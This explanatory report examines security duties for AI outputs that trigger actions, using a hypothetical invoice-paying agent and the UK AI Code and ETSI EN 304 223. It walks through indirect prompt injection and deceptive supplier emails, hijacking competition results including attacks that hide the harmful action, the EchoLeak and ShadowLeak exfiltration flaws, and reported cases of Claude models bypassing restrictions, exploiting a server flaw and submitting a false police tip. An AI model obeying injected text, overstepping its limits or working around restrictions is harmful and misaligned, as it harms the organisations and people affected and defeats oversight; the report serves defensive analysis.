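# Security obligations for AI outputs that trigger actions in other systems

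## How an AI output becomes an action in another system

An AI system takes in data and produces outputs such as text, images, predictions, scores or commands, though legal definitions differ in the details. People read many of these outputs and decide what to do next, as a lawyer does with a machine-written summary of a contract. Other outputs go to software, which acts on them. An *action-triggering output* is an AI output that another system carries out without a separate human decision, changing data, money, access, software or equipment. The system that carries it out is a *connected system*, such as a payment service, a mailbox, a code repository or the controller of a factory valve.

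Security obligations for action-triggering outputs are duties, set by a law, standard or contract, that are meant to prevent those outputs from having unauthorised effects. They can fall on the company that builds an AI system or the company that runs it. They may cover the system's permissions, the checks on each action, the human approver's role, the records, or ways to halt the system partway through a job.

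Banks connected software to statistical scores long before chatbots existed. A newer development is the *AI agent*, an AI system that plans steps and acts through connected systems with little or no human involvement between steps. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives joint advice on agents from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It contrasts agents with generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and video "intended for human use or action". It describes agents as building on generative AI by integrating with software systems, so that they can reason, plan and act without human intervention.

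### An invoice for £4,800

A hypothetical company buys goods from several hundred suppliers. Its accounts-payable system, the software that pays what the company owes, runs on a language model. The system reads the emails that suppliers send to a shared mailbox, picks out the invoices, and matches each one to a purchase order, the company's record of what it agreed to buy and at what price. It then orders payment through the bank's interface, which accepts instructions directly from software. The software vendor that sells the system rents the model from an AI developer.

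An invoice arrives for forty office chairs at £100 each, which comes to £4,800 with VAT at 20 per cent. The company lets the system pay invoices below £5,000 on its own. Larger ones wait for someone in the finance team because the company treats them as *high-impact actions*, meaning actions that are costly, hard to reverse or harmful to others if wrong.

The company and its chairs are invented, but the arrangement is ordinary. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give a similar example in their guidance, an agent that handles procurement approvals and vendor communications and has access to financial systems, email and contract repositories.

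### From the email to the bank

The path starts with the *harness*, the ordinary software around a model that supplies its inputs, holds credentials and runs its tool calls. When the chair invoice arrives, the harness puts together one long text for the model. It contains the company's standing instructions, the supplier's email, the text of the attached invoice, the matching purchase order and a list of the operations the model may ask for, each with a short description. The supplier wrote some of that text and the company wrote the rest, and the model takes it all in through the same channel. (Prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in content a model reads so that the model follows the attacker, depends on this.)

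The model then generates text, and that is all it does. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, put it flatly: language models act only through the infrastructure that surrounds them. If the model writes "This invoice matches the order and is due on Friday", a person can read the sentence and nothing else happens. But the model can also write a *tool call*, a structured output that names an operation and its parameters for software to run. For the chairs it might look like this:

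```json
{
  "id": "call_017",
  "name": "create_payment",
  "arguments": {
    "payee": "Supplier 2093",
    "sort_code": "00-00-00",
    "account_number": "12345678",
    "amount": 4800.00,
    "currency": "GBP",
    "reference": "INV-3317"
  }
}
```

The `id` lets the harness match the result to the call when several are under way at once. The `name` specifies one operation from the list that the harness supplied; a different name, such as `send_email`, would run different code. Everything under `arguments` is a parameter of the payment. `payee` points to the supplier's entry in the company's records, `sort_code` and `account_number` identify the bank account that will receive the money, `amount` and `currency` set how much is paid, and `reference` is the note that will appear on the supplier's statement. Model providers use somewhat different field names, but the structure is much the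 same.

The call contains no password or key, so it can't move money on its own. It also doesn't include the reason for the payment, such as a record that forty chairs arrived or that someone compared the invoice with the order.

Next the harness parses the text, recognises the block as a tool call, looks up `create_payment` among its available operations, and checks that the arguments have the right form. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, uses "action interface" for the part of the harness that maps model outputs to function calls, file operations, browser actions and the like. Checking the form will catch an amount with letters in it, but it won't establish whether the company owes the money. A builder can also include an *authorisation check* at this point, in which software outside the model decides whether one proposed action may go ahead,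 but the mechanism doesn't require it.

If the call passes, the harness turns it into a request in the bank's format, attaches a credential and sends it. A *credential* is a key, token or account that proves to a connected system that a request is allowed. Here it is a secret key that the bank issued to the company. In a sensible design, the key never appears in the text the model reads. The bank's software verifies the key, confirms that the account holds enough money, and pays. It has no access to the supplier's email or the purchase order, and a mistaken payment order arrives in the same form and with the same valid key as a correct one.

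The bank's reply, perhaps a confirmation number or an error code, comes back to the harness. What the survey calls an "observation interface" converts the reply into text the model can use, and the harness adds that text to the model's input. The model may then write a tool call that marks the invoice as paid in the company's ledger, or move on to the next email. Gertler and colleagues describe this loop as the most basic infrastructure an agent can have: receive a prompt, invoke the model, execute an action, observe the result, repeat.

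Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work at a security company, write in *From Intent to Execution Grant* that an agent's output may "become an input to an execution mechanism that possesses credentials". They also describe how a request changes before it is carried out: it becomes a goal, then a plan, then tool calls, and finally a concrete operation with an amount and a recipient. The final action may therefore differ materially from what the person asked for. For example, if a finance manager tells the system to "pay the invoices that are due this week", the instruction contains no sum or account number. The model supplies both at the last stage, and it may well have taken the account number from the supplier's email.

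### What the key allows

A credential's permissions limit what a tool call can do. If the bank's key allows payments of any size to any account, any well-formed call that the harness passes on will go through, funds permitting. The company could ask the bank for a narrower key that can pay only accounts on a list of approved suppliers and can't add to that list.

*Least privilege* is the rule that a system gets only the permissions its task needs. It comes from ordinary computer security and also applies to human staff and conventional software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call strict adherence to it "critical" for agents. They give two examples of violations: a calendar bot that can access everyone's meeting data when it needs only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. In both cases, someone set the permissions too broadly at the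 design stage.

### The harness

Much happens in the harness, but people don't quite agree on what the word covers. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces it from the straps that tie a horse to a cart, through the "test harness" that programmers use to run code under controlled conditions, to the software that scores AI models on benchmarks, and then to agents. Some writers now use it for a whole product and others for a single layer within one.

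The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, defines harnesses as "the orchestration layer built around one or more AI models", by which it means the scaffolding for planning, using tools, checking outputs and coordinating several agents. It prefers "harness" to "agent framework" because the term emphasises the engineered system, where it thinks the capability comes from. The agency has also issued separate guidance, announced in *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*, on how the harness influences security, governance and operational risk.

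Liu (2026) distinguishes the harness from the environment and the platform in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report. The environment is the world in which the agent works, which for the accounts-payable system includes the mailbox, the purchase orders, the ledger and the bank. The platform is the commercial channel through which a customer gets the agent, in this case the vendor's accounting product. The harness sits between them and turns model outputs into tool calls, approvals, interruptions and records.

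There is good evidence that this layer affects results. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 programming tasks in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 2 per cent with one harness and 12 per cent with another. The comparison did not hold computing effort equal, so the sixfold gap is at best a rough guide to the harness's effect. It is still a reason to be wary of any claim about what "the model" can do in a live system.

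The same authors break the harness into eight components, two of which, sandboxing and the permission model, are easy to confuse. Sandboxing sets a technical limit on which files, networks and programs the agent can reach, but the agent can still delete something it shouldn't within that limit. The permission model sorts the actions possible inside the sandbox into those the agent may take automatically, those that need a person's approval and those it may never take. In the authors' example, a research agent may search and read web pages freely but has to ask before it signs in to a site, uploads a file or submits a form.

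Written instructions are part of neither component. The company's standing instructions might tell the model never to pay an invoice without a matching purchase order. Gertler and colleagues class such guidance as part of the model's context and say that it enforces nothing, so a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion. Macedo's definition of an agent harness likewise requires at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions, along with a tool interface, active management of what enters the model's context, and a loop of reasoning, action and observation.

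### Four couplings between output and effect

The chair invoice could reach the bank by several routes, which differ in who or what decides.

In the loosest coupling, a person reads the output and acts on it. For example, the AI system writes "Invoice INV-3317 matches the order; £4,800 is due on Friday", and a clerk logs in to the bank and types in the payment. The clerk may follow the advice every time, but the AI system has no connection to the bank.

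The coupling becomes approval when the system has that connection but a person must click a button before the system can use it. The model writes the tool call, the harness holds it, and the payment goes out when the clerk clicks "approve". The clerk types nothing, so the account number that reaches the bank is the one the model wrote. This payment order is not an action-triggering output as defined above, because a person has made a separate decision, even though the same software carries it out.

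Software can also act on a score or a label. Suppose the company has no agent, only a model that compares each invoice with the purchase orders and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how well they match. The chair invoice scores 0.97. An ordinary rule in the accounting software pays every invoice that scores above 0.95, so £4,800 leaves the account. The model made no plan and wrote no tool call, and it may not even be a language model. Fraud models that freeze bank cards and spam filters that delete messages work the same way.

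Finally, an agent can chain many tool calls. For example, an agent told to clear the week's invoices opens the mailbox, reads an attachment, looks up the order, finds that the quantities don't match, emails the supplier, reads the reply, corrects the record and orders the payment. Each result feeds into the next call. Sending the email and correcting the record are themselves actions, since they take effect even if no payment follows.

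A rule that applied only to AI agents would miss software that makes payments based on a score. Under Macedo's test, a system without a loop of reasoning, action and observation is a "single-pass generator or fixed pipeline; not an agent". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners distinguish agents by their ability to pursue underspecified objectives, act autonomously and make long-term plans, and producing a matching score requires none of these. The score doesn't fit their description of generative AI either, because it is not content for people to use. Yet Liu describes a phase, around 2023 and 2024, in which engineers placed a language model at fixed points in a pipeline, scripted every step, and called the result an "agentic workflow". Whether a rule about "agentic AI" covers such a pipeline would depend on which definition the drafters had in mind.

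Which coupling applies also depends on the harness, not the model. If the company lowers the limit set there from £5,000 to £4,000, the chair invoice needs a person's approval, even though the model and its tool call are the same.

### What makes a sentence a requirement

A *security requirement* states what a system, or the organisation behind it, must do to protect against misuse, error or attack. A good one is specific enough to test, unlike "Payments shall be secure." For example, an auditor can test "The system shall reject a payment order if the account number differs from the one in the supplier's record" in a few minutes by submitting an order with one digit of the account number changed.

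In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement that an organisation must meet to claim conformity, while "should" marks a recommendation that it may decline and still conform. A "shall" binds only those to whom the document applies. A voluntary standard applies to organisations that choose to follow it or have promised a customer that they will, and a law applies to everyone within its scope.

Public agencies mostly phrase their guidance as recommendations rather than requirements. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A company that lets an agent pay its suppliers may well be going against that advice, but it has not breached a requirement.

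## How such actions cause security failures

The £4,800 payment for the office chairs can end up in a stranger's account even if no part of the system breaks down. The model writes a well-formed tool call, the harness passes it on, and the bank accepts a valid key. The cause may be that an outsider influenced what the model read, a program ran the model's text as a command, the system had access it never needed, or an early mistake affected every later step.

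### An email with new bank details

Suppose a fraudster posing as the chair supplier emails the company's shared mailbox to say that the supplier has changed banks, and gives a new account number. The email also contains instructions aimed at software, perhaps placed where a human reader wouldn't notice them, to update the supplier's record and pay any outstanding invoices to the new account.

The model receives the email along with the rest of its input and cannot reliably distinguish which parts the company wrote. If it follows the fraudster's passage, it writes one tool call that changes the supplier's record and another that orders the payment. Both calls are correctly formatted. Because the sum is below £5,000, the bank pays it without anyone in the finance team reviewing it.

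This is *indirect* prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves instructions in something the model will read later instead of typing them to the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls it "agent hijacking" when it causes an agent to take a harmful action. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 blog post, traces the weakness to an old problem in computing, systems that don't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

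A rule that the account number in a payment must match the supplier's record would not help here, because the system changed the record first. The rule protects the company only if the software that pays suppliers can't also edit their bank details.

A fraudulent email can redirect a payment without containing any hidden instruction. It falsely states that a supplier's account has changed, and the model copies the new number into the payment. This is deception rather than injection, so a filter that searches emails for instructions to the model would let it through. Similar emails also fool some human clerks, but a suspicious clerk might call the supplier, which an accounts-payable system will do only if somebody has built that step.

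### The company's key and the fraudster's payment

The fraudster has no access to the company's bank account, but gets the accounts-payable system, which does, to use its access. Security researchers have long called this the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone who lacks the authority to do something induces a program that has it to act on their behalf.

Ordinary access control does little against a confused deputy, because the request comes from the party that holds the permission. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* that a valid token (a common kind of credential) does not establish that the user's current request supports a particular action. Having the model give its reasons does not settle much either. Zhu and Wang note that a reasonable-sounding justification can leave out an external destination or hide that an untrusted document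 influenced the decision.

The manipulation can also pass through a person. InfoQ (2026) describes a controlled exercise at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. A phishing attack led an employee to give Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a plausible instruction to fetch cloud credentials and send them to an outside destination. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. This was a single scenario, so the result is not a general success rate. Because the instruction came from an authorized user, searching incoming documents for injected commands would not have detected it.

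### What the hijacking tests measured

CAISI ran its tests with AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and banking. In each scenario, an agent works on a legitimate task and comes across data that contains an attack. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. CAISI's agents ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024 and which was one of the models most resistant to hijacking at the time.

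The two best-known figures from this work, 11 per cent and 81 per cent, are success rates for different attacks on the same model. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the office tasks, and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The lower figure therefore measured resistance only to attacks that were already public, and a real attacker has no reason to use only those. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, though the team had not written them for those settings.

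CAISI also tested whether repeating an attack made it more likely to succeed. It used five attacker tasks, ranging from an innocuous email to a theft of files followed by a ransom demand, and tried each 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent on a single attempt to 80 per cent over 25 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly succeed. The 80 per cent average therefore suggests that the tasks differed greatly, with some attacks nearly always working and others hardly ever. CAISI's results by task are consistent with this. Getting the agent to run a malicious script had a high success rate, and stealing a large amount of data had a low one.

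*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, much larger test on newer models, a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, most of them from 2025. Each scenario gave an agent a harmless task and one place, such as an email or a comment in a program, where the participant could insert text. In most scenarios, a successful attack had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. In one example, an agent sorting emails marks a message about a contract deadline as read and omits it from its summary.

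The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3 per cent of attempts. They succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded most often against agents that call tools, as the accounts-payable system does (4.8 per cent), followed by agents that operate a screen (3.1 per cent) and coding agents (2.5 per cent).

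The 0.5 per cent figure and CAISI's 81 per cent measure different things, so comparing them does not show that the developers have nearly solved the problem.

| Test | Model | What counts as one trial | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, strongest existing attack | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | A finished attack on one task | 11% |
| CAISI, strongest new attack | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | A finished attack on one task | 81% |
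| Dziemian and colleagues, competition | Claude Opus 4.5 | Any attempt, failed drafts included | 0.5% |
| Dziemian and colleagues, competition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Any attempt, failed drafts included | 8.5% |
| Dziemian and colleagues, replay | Claude Opus 4.5 | An attack that had already beaten some model | 2.5% |
| Dziemian and colleagues, replay | Gemini 2.5 Pro | An attack that had already beaten some model | 45% |
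| Dziemian and colleagues, replay | Gemini 3 Pro | An attack that had already beaten some model | 16% |

CAISI's 81 per cent figure is for one polished attack, whereas the competition's rates divide successes by all attempts, including first drafts and dead ends. The competition's rates also leave out attacks that produced the harmful action but failed to hide it, even though a company that has paid a fraudster is still harmed if the payment is honestly reported afterwards. Counting those attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action about 16 per cent of the time, roughly twice its official rate, and Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so 1 to 3 per cent of the time.

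Other features of the competition made the attacks easier than they would be in real life. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they were trying to produce. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one turn with the agent. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have made them more vulnerable. In Kimi K2, the only model tested both ways, reasoning cut the success rate of replayed attacks from 35 to 30 per cent.

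The best evidence of improvement comes from the replay, in which the researchers ran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition against all 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded 16 per cent of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 45 per cent of the time against its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. This somewhat overstates the newer model's advantage, because the collection included attacks chosen for having beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro and none written against Gemini 3 Pro. CAISI had seen the same thing with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose upgraded version resisted the old attacks far better than the previous one until somebody wrote new attacks for it. So there has been real progress, but its size is uncertain. More capable models aren't automatically more resistant, either. Across the competition, the correlation between a model's score on a science test and its attack success rate was weak (r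 = −0.31) and not statistically significant.

Low success rates still matter when attempts are easy to repeat. If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 0.5 per cent, 200 attempts would give about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and a fraudster who can't see the agent's replies learns less from each failure than a participant did. But for every model in the competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that the participants were running out of ideas.

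Attacks that work on one model can also work on others. The 44 attacks in the collection that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on the other models. CAISI, which helped with the analysis, stresses in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks on more resistant models transfer to weaker ones, but seldom the reverse. An attack that beats a strong model may well also beat the cheaper model that a small accounting vendor uses.

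These figures describe models about a year old. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times since, most recently in August 2026, and its scenarios now include unintended financial transactions.

### EchoLeak

Researchers have also found such weaknesses in products that businesses were using. In 2025 the company Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an organisation's emails and documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the steps of the attack. An outside attacker sent an email containing instructions. Copilot retrieved the email while answering a user and followed the instructions, collecting other data that it had permission to read and encoding it in a web request that the attacker could observe.

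EchoLeak didn't require the victim to click anything. Copilot's output triggered a request that carried the data out, so the harm came from an action even though the product looked like a tool for answering questions. Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. EchoLeak shows that such an attack was possible in a live product, but Microsoft fixed the service and reported no known use of the flaw against customers.

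An earlier Copilot flaw leaked data only if the user clicked a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put sensitive data into that link in invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, but by 2025 Aim Security had shown an attack that needed no click.

Victims may struggle to notice such attacks, as with ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. Hidden instructions in an email directed the agent to find data in the user's inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might leave no trace in the user's browser or in monitoring software on their company's computers. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

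### Text that another program runs

Some failures need no tool call at all. The accounts-payable model might only read the supplier's name from an invoice, and ordinary code might then paste that name into a database command. Most names cause no trouble, but an apostrophe can:

```sql
UPDATE invoices SET supplier = 'O'Neill Chairs' WHERE id = 3317;
```

The database treats the apostrophe after the O as the end of the name and parses `Neill Chairs` as part of the command, which here only causes an error. An attacker could choose text that forms a valid command with a different effect. The programmer meant the whole name to be data, but the command sent to the database doesn't indicate that.

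The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, calls this kind of failure *improper output handling*, meaning that software passes a model's output to another system without enough validation and that system acts on it. The effect depends on where the text goes. According to Timeplus's summary of OWASP's 2025 list, a web browser may run a script hidden in the text, a database may run an altered query, and an operating system may run a command chosen by the attacker. Links in the output can also lead to phishing pages or leak data, as the Copilot flaws did.

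These problems are all older than language models, and programmers learned long ago to distrust what strangers type into a web form. A model's output can also contain a stranger's text word for word. The accounts-payable model, for example, copies names, references and account numbers from emails that anyone can send. Its output is easier to trust by mistake than a web form because it seems to come from inside the company.

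### Too much access

In the database example, the connected system wrongly interpreted data as a command. An agent can do just as much harm with commands that the system interprets correctly, if the agent has access to operations it should never have had. OWASP calls this *excessive agency*: a system can take damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model outputs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists OWASP's three causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy.

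The accounts-payable system could have all three. It needs to pay suppliers, so a tool for editing their bank details is excess functionality. A bank key that works for any account in the country is excess permission, because the company has only a few hundred suppliers. If the system can pay a newly changed account without human review, it has too much autonomy. None of this causes harm by itself, and the system might run for years without a problem, but the access determines how much a fraudulent email or a mistake can cost. With a key limited to approved suppliers, the bank would have refused the payment even if the model had followed the fraudster's instructions.

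OWASP publishes a ranked list of the ten main security risks for applications built on language models. In the August 2026 edition, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third and improper output handling dropped from fifth to tenth. Earlier editions relied on a vote among practitioners, but OWASP (2026) describes this one as drawing on thousands of real incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote still counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

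Both moved excessive agency up. Invicti, which sells security-testing tools, attributes the rise to the spread of agents that can modify files, send emails and call cloud services with their users' privileges. Steve Wilson, who co-led the OWASP project and is also an executive at a security company, argues that the hardest problems now lie outside the model (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems*). Despite his commercial interest, the argument fits the confused-deputy cases, where the permissions determine how large the loss can be.

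Improper output handling's fall in the OWASP ranking is weaker evidence of a decline than it looks, because a category can drop five places in a relative ranking without becoming any rarer. OWASP also widened the category, which now covers software that automatically fetches web resources mentioned in a model's output. Invicti attributes the drop to the categories above it becoming more urgent.

Prompt injection kept first place in OWASP's top ten because of the vote. It would not have made the list on the incident record alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to prevent injection, so that fewer clean cases reach public databases. That may be true, but the record could also mean that attackers seldom try injection or that victims rarely notice it. The last possibility deserves some weight because many participants in Gray Swan's competition got an agent to act without mentioning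 the action.

### Mistakes that feed the next step

An error in a single answer may go no further than the person who reads it, but an error in a chain of tool calls becomes part of the input to the next call. Suppose the agent clearing the week's invoices makes 30 tool calls and gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of a run with no mistakes is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent, so about one week in four would contain at least one wrong action. Independence is a crude assumption, since a later step sometimes catches an earlier error and sometimes repeats it, but an agent with high accuracy per step can still make mistakes in a large share of its jobs.

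Splitting the work between agents can make errors harder to spot. For example, one agent might compare invoices with purchase orders and label them "verified", while a second agent pays whatever carries that label. If the first agent mistakes a reminder for a new invoice and verifies it, the second agent receives only the label, not the email behind it, and pays for the same order twice. Text injected through an outsider's email can likewise reach the second agent as an internal message. Invicti points out that if the first agent saves the text to persistent memory, every later session that reads the memory will receive it too.

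The incident data in OWASP's 2026 list suggest that practitioners underestimate the risk from wrong AI output. OWASP's "misinformation" category covers wrong or unsupported output that looks credible enough to influence a person, an automated workflow or an agent. Practitioners voted it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, the widest gap on the list. It ended up seventh, two places higher than before. OWASP writes that "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action" once other software relies on it. Invicti gives the example of a programming assistant that reports a nonexistent critical flaw and wastes three hours of an engineer's time. An agent with write access to live systems could do more damage by making the same mistake.

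### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed cases in which Claude models, with no attacker involved, acted on real websites in ways nobody had asked for (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

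In the best-known case, Anthropic was having Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia, where it filled in and submitted a form for sending tips to the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the tip included the claim "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of the perpetrator.

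Anthropic's instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. The browser tool did not distinguish between a search box and a police form. The list covered the obvious dangers but omitted an ordinary one, which is an easy mistake to make when an agent can visit any page on the web.

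Most of the other cases had a different cause. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic classes them as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Better-written instructions would help with a gap like the one in the Philadelphia case, but they would do little to stop a model from getting around limits it already has.

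Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than some it had disclosed earlier in the year. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. As a result, outputs that would have been harmless in a closed test environment became intrusions. Anthropic's first search, through some 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents.

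Whether an attacker caused the harm makes little practical difference to the affected organisation, though people may disagree about whether harm without an attacker belongs under "security". The Philadelphia police found the false tip in their website's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator. They looked for it only because Anthropic told them about it in October, and they called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

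## Whether voluntary AI security standards and guidance cover these outputs

Suppose the company with the chair invoice is in the UK and wants to follow a recognised security standard before it connects its accounts-payable system to the bank. It would probably start with the government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary document whose 13 principles range from staff training to the disposal of old models. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has since turned the Code into an international standard, as the government intended. That standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), keeps all 13 principles and most of the wording.

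Neither text is law, but the ETSI text has a higher standing because it is a European Standard. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Those deadlines apply to the standards bodies, not to companies.

### Actions in the definitions

ETSI defines an AI system as one that "generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set. This definition does not list actions, which appear only in a note to the definition of "prediction", ETSI's term for the primary output of an AI system. According to the note, recommendations, decisions and actions can follow a prediction as "additional outputs".

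This has little effect on the standard's scope. The words "such as" make the list a set of examples, and a payment order written by a language model is content in any case. The company's simpler alternative, a model that scores invoices and triggers a payment when the score is above 0.95, also produces a listed kind of output. Both systems therefore fall under the standard. The Code's glossary also covers both, because it defines AI by the tasks it performs, with "varying levels of autonomy", and doesn't list outputs.

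Neither set of definitions distinguishes an output that a person reads from one that a bank carries out. This omission matters more for the duties, because the drafters had no term for the second kind of output when writing them. Neither text uses the word "agent" in its provisions.

### Provisions that reach the payment indirectly

Both texts place most duties on Developers, who create or adapt an AI system, and System Operators, who deploy it. In the example, the software vendor is a Developer and the company is a System Operator. Five provisions come closest to covering the payment. The numbers below are ETSI's, and the same provisions appear in the Code as 2.6, 2.2, 9.4, 9.4.1 and 12.1.

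| Provision | Force | Who owes it | Effect on the chair payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-6, permissions on other systems | Shall | Developers and System Operators | The bank key allows only what the system needs in order to pay suppliers |
| 5.1.2-2, withstanding attacks and failures | Shall | Developers and System Operators | The system resists the fraudster's email, by whatever means they choose |
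| 5.2.5-4, outputs that reveal the model or its training data | Should | Developers | None |
| 5.2.5-4.1, outputs that give users unintended influence | Should | Developers | Little or none |
| 5.4.2-1, logging | Shall | System Operators | The company has a record of the payment afterwards |

Of the five provisions, only the one on permissions plainly addresses connected systems. It applies whenever an AI system interacts with other systems, and it requires that permissions be "only provided as required for functionality" and that somebody assess their risks. Under this provision, the company could hardly justify giving a system that pays invoices a tool for editing bank details. But a permission covers a whole kind of action. If the company often takes on new suppliers, the system may need a key that can pay accounts it has never paid before, which would include the fraudster's. The company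 can assess and document that risk and still keep the key.

The requirement to withstand attacks is much broader, covering "adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, which reasonably describes an email with hidden instructions. Its introduction also lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. An email that contains no instructions but gives false account details for a supplier fits less well. It would probably have to count as an unexpected input, even though a supplier mailbox routinely receives emails about payment details.

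The first of the two provisions on outputs concerns outputs from which System Operators or End-users could reconstruct the training data or hidden parts of the model. The second concerns outputs that give the same two groups "unintended influence over the system". Neither deals with checking payment orders, although their titles suggest they might. The fraudster belongs to neither group, and the company fears influence over its bank account, not over the model. Both provisions are also recommendations, and their place under the principle on testing and evaluation suggests testing samples of outputs rather than approving or rejecting each output in live use.

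The logging requirement covers the payment, since System Operators have to log "system and user actions" and a payment is surely a system action. ETSI recommends that they also analyse the logs for anomalies and unexpected behaviour. This may help the company discover the fraud and perhaps recover some of the money, but only after the bank has paid.

Other ETSI provisions could arguably be read as requiring a check. ETSI requires threat modelling to address the security risks of any new setting, so the company would have to reassess those risks before raising its limit for automatic payments from £5,000 to £10,000. It would then have to apply controls to the risks it found. But ETSI allows System Operators to choose those controls based on their cost and the organisation's risk tolerance, so a company willing to accept losing £4,800 now and then could decide to do without a check.

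Similarly, systems "should" have capabilities that enable human oversight, but the stronger duty to maintain technical measures applies only where human oversight is one of the risk controls. If a company has chosen not to review small payments, human oversight isn't one of its controls for those payments, so the stronger duty doesn't apply to them.

Both texts define guardrails as predefined rules that "control and limit an AI system's outputs and behaviours", which would include an authorisation check on payments. However, the term appears in only one provision, which recommends that Developers include guardrails in their documentation, and neither text requires anyone to have guardrails.

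### The missing check

None of these provisions requires anyone to check an output before another system carries it out. The company could meet every "shall" in the standard, with a narrow key, a risk assessment, pre-launch security tests, an incident plan and a complete log, and still lose the £4,800. When the fraudster's email arrived, the model would write the payment order, the harness would send it, the bank would pay, and the log would record the payment.

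An auditor might object that a system which pays a fraudster because of an email has not withstood an attack. This is probably the best argument that the standard already contains the duty. But every model in Gray Swan's competition gave way to at least some attacks, so if "withstand" means that no attack ever succeeds, nobody can build a conforming agent on today's language models. ETSI can't have meant that, because it also notes that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" whatever controls people apply. The word has to mean some reasonable degree of resistance, and the standard doesn't specify the degree or the method. The company could point to a model trained to resist injection and a filter on incoming email, and the auditor would have no provision to cite for insisting on a check at the point of payment.

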